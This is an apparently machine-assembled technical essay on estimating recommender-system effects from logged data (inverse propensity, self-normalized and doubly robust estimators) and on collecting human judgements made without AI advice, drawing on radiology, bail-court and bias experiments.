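Some advice effect may also remain, because people who see a random item in a personalized feed may assume the system chose it for them, even if the service leaves the label off. Kuaishou's users had no reason to think otherwise. Telling them which videos were random would remove the implied recommendation, but it might also make them skip those videos without looking.

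Every random draw also comes from a filtered pool. KuaiRand's pool had 7,583 videos, while the ordinary recommendations in the same dataset covered about 32 million. Yahoo used only songs that already had at least 500 ratings, which excluded obscure music. Some filtering is necessary, since no company should show people dangerous material to get better data. But an item outside the pool has a propensity of zero, so adding more random slots won't reveal whether anyone wants it.

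A listener's reaction to a random item also depends on the surrounding feed. A folk song in the middle of an hour of jazz may annoy a listener who would have enjoyed it in an evening of folk. The log would then show a dislike of folk that is partly annoyance at the interruption. For the Yahoo and Coat datasets, people rated a batch of random items together, which reduced this problem. But rating a 30-second clip in a survey differs from choosing to spend an evening with a record. A music service could randomize entire listening sessions instead, though few listeners would put up with many of them.

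Finally, a random item can itself influence the person who sees it. If a service trains its recommender on responses to random items, each response can change what the listener hears next, as the bedtime clips changed people's video recommendations. It may also change what the listener comes to like. Keeping those responses out of training would prevent the change in recommendations, but the service would lose one of the main benefits of exploring. Even then, a listener who discovers folk through a random slot may keep playing it.

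## Estimating responses to a different system from old logs

*Counterfactual evaluation* means estimating from old logs how people would have responded to a different system. A music service that has chosen some items at random and logged the probabilities can estimate how many plays a new recommender would have received, without showing that recommender to anyone. The same calculation can remove selection effects from a preference signal by estimating how people would have responded to an imaginary system that offers every genre equally often.

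### Inverse propensity weighting

The *logging system* is the recommender that produced the log, and the *new system* is the one the service wants to evaluate. Each record in the log contains:

- the situation x, such as who the listener is and what time it is
- the item a that the logging system showed
- the response r, which is 1 for a play and 0 otherwise
- the item's propensity under the logging system, written p_old(a|x)

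The service can run the new system on the same situation to find p_new(a|x), the probability with which it would have shown the same item. The *inverse propensity* estimate of the new system's play rate, from n records, is

V = (1/n) × Σ w × r, where w = p_new(a|x) / p_old(a|x)

The ratio w is the record's weight. If the new system would show an item five times as often as the logging system did, each record of that item counts five times.

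The jazz and folk listener's log has 900 jazz slots with 450 plays and 100 folk slots with 50 plays. The propensities are 0.9 for jazz and 0.1 for folk. For a new system that offers an even mix, the estimate is

(450 × 0.5/0.9 + 50 × 0.5/0.1) / 1,000 = 0.5

Each genre contributes 250 weighted plays, so the listener likes them equally.

Dividing plays by slots gives the same answer here, but it can mislead when propensities differ between situations. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Slate Recommendations with Sequential Reward Interactions* (McInerney, Brost and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a service that mostly recommends pop to younger users. If younger users play more of everything, pop will have a high play rate in the log even if nobody prefers it. Weighting corrects this because the propensity of a pop song is high for a young user and low for an older one.

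Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because it depends heavily on the 100 folk records, each with a weight of five. The *effective sample size* measures this loss as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the even mix, it is 1,000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²), or 360. The 1,000 records give an estimate about as precise as 360 records from a system that actually offered an even mix. The loss is much greater if the logging system rarely offered folk.

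| Folk's share of 1,000 slots | Weight of each folk record | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 40 |
| 10% | 5 | 360 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 640 |
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 |

### Self-normalized estimates

The number of folk slots in a log depends partly on luck. Suppose each slot has a 10% chance of going to folk, and folk gets 120 slots instead of the expected 100. The listener still plays half of everything, but the inverse propensity estimate for the even mix rises to 54.4%. For a listener who plays every song, the estimate would be 109%.

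The *self-normalized* estimate avoids such results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

V = Σ (w × r) / Σ w

This gives 50% for the first listener and 100% for the second. Over many logs of 1,000 slots, it reduces the standard error of the even-mix estimate from about 3.4 percentage points to 2.6. It also cancels any error that multiplies every propensity by the same factor, but it introduces a small bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

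Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that an additive correction is at least as accurate as self-normalizing in large samples. It subtracts a constant from every response before weighting and adds it back afterwards. Self-normalizing is nearly the same as using the new system's own play rate as the constant, which is usually not the best choice. For the jazz and folk listener it is the best choice, so the additive correction offers no improvement. The additive correction can be substantially more accurate when the two systems differ a lot, but Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalizing a convenient default for very small samples.

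### Doubly robust estimates

Instead of using weights, a service could fit a model that predicts the response to any item in any situation, then average its predictions over what the new system would show. The estimate from this *direct method* is only as accurate as the model. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) point out in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that the model may be most accurate for items the new system would seldom show, because it is usually fitted without reference to the new system.

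The *doubly robust* estimate starts with the model's predictions and uses weighted records to correct them:

V = (1/n) × Σ [m(x, new) + w × (r − m(x, a))]

Here m(x, a) is the predicted response to the item shown, and m(x, new) is the average prediction for the items the new system might show.

Suppose the model correctly predicts that the listener plays 50% of jazz songs but wrongly predicts 40% of folk songs. The direct method gives 45% for an even mix. In the log, the listener played ten more folk songs than the model predicted. Each has a weight of 5, so together they add 50 plays per 1,000 slots, or 5 percentage points, and bring the estimate to the correct 50%.

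If the model is right, its errors average out to zero whatever the weights are, so wrong propensities don't bias the estimate. The estimate is therefore unbiased if either the model or the propensities are accurate, but usually biased if both are wrong. For example, with the same faulty model and a logged propensity for folk of 20% instead of 10%, the estimate is 47.5%.

A good model can also make the estimate more precise, but it helps little when positive responses are rare. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) explains why, drawing on work at the advertising company Criteo. People click on roughly one display advertisement in a thousand, so even a perfect model can only predict about 0.001 where the actual response is 0 or 1. Subtracting that prediction removes almost none of the noise.

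### Missing items, rare items and wrong propensities

Reweighting old logs cannot recover responses to an item that the logging system never showed. Suppose the system offered only jazz, and the listener played 500 of the 1,000 songs. For a new system that offers jazz and folk equally, the inverse propensity estimate of the play rate is 25%, as if the listener would never play folk. The self-normalized estimate is 50%, as if folk were as popular as jazz. For folk, the doubly robust estimate relies entirely on its model's prediction. All three calculations run without any warning that the logs contain no data on folk.

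Estimating responses to a new system from old logs requires *common support*, which means the logging system must have had some chance of showing every item that the new system might show in the same situation. A recommender that always shows its top-ranked items doesn't meet this requirement, no matter how many records it produces.

A very small chance of showing a record meets the requirement but produces a very large weight. If the logging system showed a record with a probability of 0.1% and the new system would always show it, the weight is 1,000. That record will appear about once in a log of 1,000 slots, so the estimated play rate will be 0% or 100% depending on a single response. Gao and colleagues suggest using Kuaishou's random videos for this kind of evaluation but acknowledge that the estimates have high variance.

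Companies often cap the weights, for example by counting any weight above 100 as 100. This reduces the noise but leaves out part of the response to the items the new system favours most, which are presumably the ones its designers expect to do well. For one Criteo test, Gilotte and colleagues looked for a cap that would let them detect a 1% improvement. The cap had to be below about 100 to keep the noise low enough, but above 10²³ to guarantee that the bias was small enough.

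Wrong propensities cause a bias that more data won't remove. If the software logs 80% for jazz and 20% for folk when the true figures are 90% and 10%, the inverse propensity estimate for the even mix is 40.6% instead of 50%. This mismatch could arise if a later filter removed some folk songs after the software had logged their probabilities. Dudík and colleagues note that companies usually know their own systems well, but rarely perfectly, because of engineering constraints in complex applications.

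### Lists and long sequences

Most services show several items together, and even a catalogue of only 100 songs can fill ten ordered places in about 63 quintillion ways. The logging system will almost never have shown the exact list that the new system would choose, so nearly every weight is close to zero and a few are very large. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) gives this as the reason the usual weighting methods can't be applied directly to search results.

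A common remedy weights each item separately, assuming that the response to it depends only on the item and its position. Playlists break this assumption. In McInerney and colleagues' data, listeners skipped 41% of songs overall, but 78% of songs that came right after a skip and 21% of the others.

McInerney and colleagues developed an estimate that lets the response to each song depend on what happened with the song before. It multiplies the weights of successive songs, going back only as far as the effective sample size stays above a chosen threshold.

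They checked it against a six-week live test in 2019 on a large music-streaming platform. About four million users heard 15 popular playlists in one of four kinds of shuffle. One was random, and the other three favoured popular songs, songs the user was likely to enjoy, or songs that sounded like the previous one. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) when they used the random shuffle's log to estimate the results of all four.

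| Method | Error in unskipped songs out of ten | Error in listening time per session |
|---|---|---|
| Weight the whole list at once | 1.893 | 303.0 seconds |
| Weight each song separately | 0.263 | 63.2 seconds |
| Allow for the previous song | 0.194 | 43.3 seconds |

The new method is clearly the best of the three, but its typical error was about as large as the gap between the best and worst shuffles. The four shuffles differed by at most 0.23 unskipped songs and 36.2 seconds. Errors in the same direction for all four would not change their order, but a company could not rely on such a rough estimate to measure a small improvement.

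Increasing the log from 50,000 sessions to 5 million did not noticeably help the method that weights each song separately, because its error came mainly from the false assumption that songs don't affect each other.

Weights also multiply over time. In the jazz and folk example, evaluating an even mix for one slot reduces the effective sample size to 36% of the actual sample. For ten slots in a row, the fraction is 0.36 to the power 10, so a million ten-slot sequences give an effective sample size of about 37. For 20 slots, even a billion sequences give an effective sample size of about one.

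*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a recommender that learns from old sessions by multiplying ratios in this way, using estimates of the logging system's propensities. Small errors in these estimates can also compound. If every ratio is 5% too high, the product over 20 steps is about 2.65 times its correct value.

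### Comparisons with live tests

Gilotte and colleagues compared log-based estimates with the results of 39 live tests at Criteo, which covered a few hundred billion recommendations. They capped all the weights at 100 and tried four ways of handling the resulting bias.

| Method | Correlation with live result | Predicted improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap only | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
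| Cap and self-normalize across all records | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Self-normalize within groups of similar expected value | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Normalize in each situation | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

The last two methods do better because a new system may affect some users more than others. In Gilotte and colleagues' illustration, 10% of customers are registered and bring in 10 units each, while the rest bring in 1, for an average of 1.9. A new system raises the registered customers to 12 and the average to 2.1. But it also changes what registered customers see more than what others see, so the cap cuts their weights the most. Self-normalizing across everyone then gives an average of 1.8, which is below the old system's 1.9, so the company would wrongly reject the new system.

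Even the best method was wrong about nearly half of the improvements it predicted. Gilotte and colleagues worry more about missed improvements, since a falsely predicted improvement leads to one unnecessary live test, whereas the company may never try a good system it rejected because of the estimate.

Netflix reports much closer agreement between estimates and live tests, though for a narrower question. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Engagement*, estimate how much viewing the service would lose if it removed a particular row of titles from the homepage. Their system shows some rows by chance and logs the probabilities. They multiply a row's estimated effect when it is available by the probability that it is available. Across 11 live tests in which Netflix removed rows, the estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the results (R² = 0.82). Criteo's best correlation,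 0.49, corresponds to about 24%.

The two figures are not directly comparable because Netflix was evaluating rows it had already shown, with at least 100 observations of each, while Criteo was judging new systems. Guo and colleagues also tried several estimators before choosing a self-normalized one. If they used the same 11 tests to choose it, the agreement may somewhat overstate its accuracy.

Estimates from old logs can sometimes identify the better of two similar systems more reliably than a live test. In *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) ran simulations with viewing data from 1,411 people who each watched nearly all of 3,327 videos, so they could calculate which system was truly better. In 10,000 trials with one pair of similar systems, a simulated live test picked the worse system 27.49% of the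 time, compared with 9.05% for inverse propensity estimates from one system's log.

The two log-based estimates were each less precise than their live counterparts, but they came from the same records. If the log contained unusually keen viewers, both estimates were too high, and much of that error canceled out when they were compared. This advantage shrinks as the systems diverge, because the weights become more extreme.

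Weighting can also make live tests more precise. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, observes that when two systems are equally likely to show an item, the response to it adds noise but no information about which system is better. He pools the records from both groups and weights each one by the difference between the two systems' probabilities of showing the item, divided by the item's overall probability of being shown in the test. Suppose one system offers jazz 90% of the time and the other 80%, and the listener plays half of everything offered. If each system is assigned half of the slots, this method needs only about a fiftieth of the data a standard comparison needs.

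Konishi and colleagues arrived at the same weights for an even split, without subtracting a constant. In their simulations, reducing the error rate to 5% took 100 to 200 records instead of 350 to 400.

### When exposure has changed the listener

Now suppose the "picked for you" label has raised the listener's jazz plays to 540 out of 900. To estimate the play rate for jazz, the service can evaluate an imaginary system that offers only jazz, which gives (540/0.9)/1,000, or 60%. If the label is removed and the listener still plays 540 songs months later, the estimate is again 60%. Counterfactual evaluation corrects for which songs the system showed, but not for how showing them changed the listener.

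Dudík and colleagues' version assumes that the chance of each response depends only on the situation and the item, and never changes. It also assumes that new situations arise independently of what the system did before. A recommender that changes people's tastes breaks both assumptions. *Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization* (2020) relaxes the first by allowing preferences to change over time, and *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits* (Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) lets responses depend on how earlier content has shifted preferences. But these methods have to model the change, and the weights alone do not remove it.

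In *Towards Fair Personalization by Avoiding Feedback Loops*, Çapan, Bozal and colleagues (2019) simulated a user who made 10,000 choices, each between two of five options. When the system included one mediocre option in every pair, a simple count of choices overestimated the user's liking for it. A model that accounted for which two options were offered each time removed the error. They state that they ignored the possibility that repeated exposure changes a user's interests, so the result covers only a user with fixed tastes.

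An advice effect is easier to remove, provided the service sometimes hides the label at random. The service can then treat labelled and unlabelled jazz as different items and estimate how often the listener would play jazz under a system that never uses the label. If the listener plays 60% of labelled jazz and 50% of unlabelled jazz, the estimate is 50%. After a lasting change, the listener would play 60% of both, and hiding the label would no longer help.

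Jeunen's weighting, the more precise analysis of live tests, has the same limitation because it assumes that an item gets the same response in both groups. Suppose the system that offers 80% jazz also raises its users' play rate for jazz from 50% to 60%, while the other system's users still play half of everything they are offered. A standard comparison shows an improvement of 8 percentage points, but Jeunen's weighting shows a loss of about 0.5 points. A company that wants to detect lasting changes in how users respond should therefore use the standard comparison, even though it needs more data.

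### Randomizing whole histories

In principle, the service could recover the effect of past exposure by treating a listener's entire history as a single item, and how much jazz they play at the end of a year as the response. It could then estimate what people's tastes would have become under a different system by weighting each listener by how likely their history was under that system, relative to the logging system. Medical researchers face a similar problem with *dynamic treatment regimes*, which are rules for choosing each treatment based on the patient's previous treatments and results. Dudík and colleagues point out that these treatments typically affect a patient's future condition, unlike the recommendations in their own model.

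Old logs can be used to estimate how listeners would respond after a year without personalized recommendations only if the logging system randomized throughout the year, with known probabilities and some chance of producing every relevant history. Inserting a few random items is far from enough. If each slot has a 1% chance of being random, the probability of 20 random slots in a row is 1 in 10^40, so no such log will contain a listener who went a year without personalized recommendations.

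*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes a less demanding approach, which summarizes each listener's history as a "state". The logging system then needs only some chance of making each recommendation in each state, rather than some chance of producing each complete history. The estimate can still be wrong if the state leaves out something that affects later responses, such as a gradual change in taste, or if the log has gaps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a pricing simulation in which log-based evaluation ranked systems incorrectly because the log did not cover the states those systems would have led to.

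The service can avoid multiplying weights by randomizing each listener once for the whole year. If it assigns 1% of new listeners to a holdout group with no recommender, each of their histories has a known propensity, and the self-normalized estimate is the group's average. The service could also assign other groups to a year of different mixes, such as more folk or weaker personalization, and learn how taste responds to each. These comparisons would still not account for any spillover between the groups.

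### What the estimates cost

Estimating responses from an old log doesn't require any user to try an inferior system. It is also faster than a live test. At Airbnb, evaluation with historical data takes one or two hours, while a live test takes weeks. The company considers evaluation with historical data less accurate and uses it to choose which systems to test live.

Users get a worse service while the logs are being collected, because the logging system has to show some items by chance. In the playlist test, sessions with the random shuffle were about 4% shorter than those with the shuffle that favoured songs the user was likely to enjoy. McInerney and colleagues consider long periods of completely random logging highly undesirable for this reason. Partly random systems reduce this harm, but their logs produced less accurate estimates in the same test. With the log from the shuffle that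 favoured popular songs, the best method's error in unskipped songs was 0.391, twice as large as with the log from the random shuffle.

A service can use the same randomized log to evaluate many systems. But the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the winning system needs a fresh test. The log also becomes outdated, because reweighting last year's records to match a new system doesn't update the responses in them.

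## Decisions made without AI advice

Reweighting can remove the effect of AI advice from a log only if the log includes some decisions that people made without the advice. An *unassisted judgement* is a decision or rating that a person makes without having seen any AI output on the case. An organization can collect these by asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's output, by withholding the output on randomly chosen cases, or by switching the AI off for a while.

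Most experiments on these designs come from medicine, courts and psychology laboratories, and most involve questions with a right answer, such as whether an X-ray shows a disease. Researchers can then check whether the AI made people more or less accurate. A listener's taste for jazz has no right answer to check against, so the results only partly carry over to preferences.

### Recording a judgement before the AI's output appears

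Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the effect of judging before seeing AI advice on 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. The radiologists all examined the same 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. An AI tool gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those at 60% or above.

Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before clicking a button to reveal the output, and could then revise their answers. Median experience was nine years in both groups.

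| | Output shown with the X-ray | Provisional diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnoses that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Flagged findings reported, critical only | 67% | 65% |
| Flagged findings reported, non-critical only | 76% | 65% |
| Accuracy of final diagnoses | 91% | 90% |
| X-rays on which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

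The gap in overall agreement looks small partly because most dogs did not have most of the findings, and both groups usually agreed with the AI when a finding was absent. The AI influenced radiologists' reports more when it flagged something, especially if the finding was not urgent. The AI alone was 94% accurate, but the group that immediately saw its output gained little from agreeing with it more often, because they also agreed more often when it was wrong.

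Fogliato and colleagues expected the extra step to take time but found no slowdown. The two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per X-ray, with medians of 139 and 152. Individual radiologists' averages ranged from about one minute to more than six, so a study of 19 people could easily have missed a moderate difference. But those who judged first felt the AI helped their speed less, rating it 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group.

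The provisional diagnosis is the useful one for collecting clean data, and the software can save it whatever happens next. The radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses, including about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. Committing to an answer seems to have made them less willing to reconsider it. This keeps even the final diagnoses fairly free of AI influence, but it also means that good advice goes unused.

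### Asking what people expect of a film

The MovieLens experiment used the same idea to study preferences. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021), in *The Value of Recommender Systems*, set out the procedure before they had results:

1. When a user logs in, at most once a day, the site asks which films they have watched since their last visit.
2. It shows them posters of other films. For each one they haven't seen, they give the rating they expect it to deserve and say how certain they are.
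3. Only then does the home page appear, with eight recommended films at the top.
4. At the next login, the site asks again about some of the same films, including some that it has recommended in the meantime and some that it has not.

The questions leave out the site's predicted rating. The plan cites a 2003 study by Cosley and colleagues, who found that showing users a predicted rating can push their own ratings up or down.

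Asking users what rating they expect to give a film, both before and after they see a recommendation, can show how the advice changes their expectations. Suppose a user expects to give a film 3.5 stars, sees it recommended with a prediction of 4.5, and then expects to give it 4.0. Over the same period, their expectations for similar films that the site did not recommend rise by 0.1 stars. The recommendation then accounts for about 0.4 stars of the 0.5-star increase.

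The first answer is an unassisted judgement of preference, but it is also a forecast based on little more than a poster, and the recommender still has some influence on it. The site asks only about films that its algorithm already rates highly for that user, so a selection effect remains. The study also required participants to have already rated more than 100 films, and years of recommendations may have shaped their expectations. Asking the questions also slightly increased viewing.

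### Learning from advice on earlier cases

When people judge a case before seeing the AI's output on it, that output can't affect their answer, but they may have learned from its output on earlier cases. Glickman and Sharot (2024) demonstrated this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, using a task that had a right answer. Participants saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and decided whether it looked more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but the AI answered "more sad" about 65% of the time.

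Fifty people first did the task alone, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In each of the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The answers they gave before seeing the AI's were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block and 61.4% in the last. People who saw other participants' answers instead of the AI's showed no significant drift.

In the radiology experiment, a radiologist who judged each X-ray before seeing the AI's output on it had still seen the AI's output on 39 others by the last X-ray. An organization that uses this design should therefore log how much AI output each person has already seen, and treat the earliest judgements as the least influenced by AI.

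Learning from an AI can also make people's own estimates more accurate. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, again answering before they saw the AI's estimate. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated rightward movement increased participants' average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points.

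Because the dots have a true direction, researchers can tell whether people's judgments have improved or been distorted. There is no correct answer to check against when a listener's first answers drift towards jazz after months of jazz recommendations. Asking listeners whether the system influenced them is unlikely to help either. In the dots experiment, people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal.

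### Withholding advice on random cases

Some decision processes can't include a provisional answer, and in others, having to give one may change how people behave. An organization can instead withhold the AI's output on randomly chosen cases and keep the rest of the process the same.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, did this in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge decides whether an arrested person must pay cash bail or can go free on a "signature bond", a signed promise to return for trial. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

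Clerks calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. They assigned numbers in order of arrival, and prosecutors could not see which number was next, so nobody could steer a case into either group.

The first year of the trial produced 1,891 cases. The judge chose a signature bond in 705 of the 943 cases without a printout and 705 of the 948 with one, so the scores appear to have had almost no effect on the overall rate. But counts from the same trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) show two changes in opposite directions that nearly cancel out.

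| Recommendation | Judge set cash bail, printout withheld | Judge set cash bail, printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| All cases | 25% (238 of 943) | 26% (243 of 948) |

Seeing the recommendation moved the judge towards it in both kinds of case. Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), but the changes in the judge's decisions nearly canceled out in the total. This comparison requires a score for every case, including those where the judge does not see it. A music service that hides its "picked for you" label at random should likewise record which songs would have had the label.

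### What the withheld cases identify

The cases where the printout is withheld show how the judge decides, on average, without it. Subtracting that average from the average with a printout gives the average effect of the advice. Like a holdout group, this design measures only average effects. Recording the judge's provisional judgement before showing the printout provides both decisions on the same case, although committing to an answer may change the second one.

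Withheld cases can also show whether advice made decisions more accurate, even though some outcomes are missing. If the judge sets cash bail, nobody learns whether that person would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 people would have. The judge gives signature bonds to 500 of them without the printout and to 520 with it, so the number who face bail unnecessarily falls from 100 to 80. Nobody actually knows the figure of 600, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups on average, so the difference between 520 and 500 gives the improvement of 20.

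Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The recommendations alone tended to do worse than the judge, mostly because too many of them were for cash bail.

Bail decisions also depend on how much risk a community should accept to keep people out of jail. This is closer to a preference because, unlike whether someone returns to court, it has no right answer. The formula behind the recommendation has a tolerance for risk built in. A system that learned from decisions made with the recommendation could wrongly attribute some of that tolerance to the judge.

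The influence was modest in this trial, which seems typical of courts. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. *Triage Score* (2026) analyses a newer randomized trial of the same assessment in Utah, where the researchers could also see all the information available to judges.

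### When the same person sees both kinds of case

A judge who sees the score printout in half of all cases may learn its pattern and apply it to the rest. The score would then partly influence decisions in cases where the printout was withheld. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, raise this problem and point out that only one judge took part in the Dane County trial.

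They are more concerned about the opposite possibility, that a judge who wants to treat all cases consistently will ignore the printout even when it is provided. In one version of their model, the judge follows the score only after seeing it in more than a certain share of earlier cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that shows the score in half of the cases will find almost no influence. If the court then adopted the score for every case, the judge would follow every recommendation. In this example, decisions in the withheld cases would be free of the score's influence, but the trial would greatly underestimate that influence on later decisions.

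Imai and colleagues tested whether the judge decided cases differently when more cases on the previous hearing day had come with a printout. They found no sign of a difference (p = 0.71). But their simulations suggest that the test could reliably detect only a large effect, multiplying the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7. The test also covered only the previous hearing day, so it would probably have missed gradual learning over months.

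Researchers could randomize how often each decision-maker receives advice, a design that Raji and Liu take from economics. Some judges might never see the AI's score, some might see it half the time, and others might always see it. Judges who never see it provide the cleanest comparison, but the trial then needs many judges because each one has habits that affect all their cases.

Withholding advice in only a few cases lets people have it for most decisions, but makes the estimate of how they decide without it less precise. If a person makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and the system withholds advice on 5% of them, the standard error of their unassisted "yes" rate is about 7 percentage points. Withholding advice on half of them reduces the standard error to about 2 points.

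### Judgements during AI-free periods

Switching the AI off for everyone for a week or a month is simpler than withholding it case by case. But people deciding during an AI-free period have usually been using the AI until recently, so their decisions may still reflect its influence. X users' opinions, for example, did not shift back when researchers turned the feed algorithm off.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, measured what people retain after an AI is removed. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease from images of tissue made up of dark and light cells. Disease meant more dark cells than light for half of the participants, and more light cells than dark for the other half. The AI was always wrong about samples with 40% dark cells and right about all others, so any tendency to misclassify those samples could be traced to the AI.

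In one experiment, 100 people classified 60 samples with an AI's help and then 25 without it, while 99 others worked alone throughout. In the samples where the AI was always wrong, the AI group erred 35% of the time with its help and 18% after losing it, compared with 6% and 5% for the other group. In a later experiment with longer unassisted work, the error rate was 37% with the AI and still 33% without it.

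The unassisted phases also included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer under the instructions. In the first of these experiments, people who had used the AI classified these samples in the direction of its bias 58% of the time, compared with 43% for those who had not. In the later experiment, the figures were 74% and 53%. The lack of a right answer makes these cases the closest to preferences, but participants were still trying to make a diagnosis rather than saying what they liked.

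Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough to prevent this. In the later experiment, about 81% of participants said they had noticed some. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that warnings reduced the bias people acquired, but people who had used the AI still made more errors than those who had worked alone.

AI-generated images can have a similar effect without any advice. Glickman and Sharot showed people pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, about 85% of which showed white men. When participants later chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, they picked the white man 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4% before they saw the pictures. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the share fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%. The result shows that AI output can affect later choices about different people,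 although participants were making a judgement about the world rather than expressing a preference.

Both research teams tested people shortly after exposure. Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but their unassisted phase was part of the same task. Glickman and Sharot say further research needs to establish how long the effect lasts.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied doctors' everyday work at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI to help detect polyps during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain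 part of the fall.

This evidence is about doctors' skill rather than their preferences, but a loss of skill could also distort a preference signal. A listener who has relied on recommendations for years may have become worse at finding new music. If the service switches off recommendations for a week, the listener may play less new music even though they want just as much as before.

### Carry-over and washout periods

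Medical researchers face a similar problem in crossover trials, in which each patient receives two treatments in turn. Some get treatment A first and others get B first, and researchers compare each patient's responses to the two. The problem, called *carry-over*, occurs when the first treatment still affects the patient during the second period.

The later tissue experiment had this form, because half of the participants used the AI first and the other half worked alone first.

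| Order | First phase errors | Second phase errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

Comparing each group's results with and without the AI gives an AI effect of 4 percentage points for people who started with the AI and 30 for those who started alone, or 17 on average. Comparing only the two groups' first phases, before any carry-over was possible, gives 30 points. The crossover comparison underestimates the effect by almost half because people who had already used the AI kept making its errors.

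To reduce carry-over, researchers leave a *washout period* between treatments and ignore what happens during it. In drug trials, they can base the period's length on how fast the body eliminates the drug. If half of what remains disappears each day, only about 3% is left after five days. Nobody has measured a comparable rate for AI influence on preferences, and some of that influence may never disappear.

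Suppose a recommender has raised a listener's play rate for jazz from 50% to 60%, and the service then switches it off. The table compares two cases, one where the whole increase fades, halving every two weeks, and one where half of the increase is permanent.

| Weeks since switching off | Whole increase fades | Half is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| 4 | 52.5% | 56.3% |
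| 10 | 50.3% | 55.2% |

After ten weeks, both play rates are nearly stable, but only one is close to the baseline. A stable rate therefore shows that the temporary influence has faded, not that the listener has returned to their original taste. Checking whether they have returned to it requires earlier records or a comparison group that never had the recommender.

A long washout also gives tastes time to change for other reasons. Collecting unassisted judgements from new users before switching the AI on is more reliable, but it does not protect their later judgements. In the tissue experiment, people's error rate rose from 7% when they worked alone to 37% once they had the AI.

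### Time, worse decisions and refusal

Asking for a judgement first took no measurable extra time in the radiology experiment, but the radiologists had to examine every X-ray anyway. It is likely to add more time when an AI would otherwise do most of the work. For example, a person who normally edits a chatbot's draft would have to write their own before seeing it.

Withholding advice can also lead to worse decisions, though there was no measurable loss of accuracy in Dane County. In the radiology experiment, the AI was more accurate than the people using it, so withholding its output on real patients could lead to missed diseases. Asking people to judge first is easier to justify because they still receive the advice before making a final decision, even if they rarely act on it.

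People may also refuse to work without AI. The research organization METR (2026) ran into this problem in a study of how AI affects software developers' productivity, not their preferences. The 57 developers in the study listed more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason.

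Tasks that developers kept out of the study were missing from both groups. The comparison could still be fair, but it mostly covered work where AI mattered less. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. The unfinished tasks were missing only from the no-AI group, so the groups were no longer comparable.

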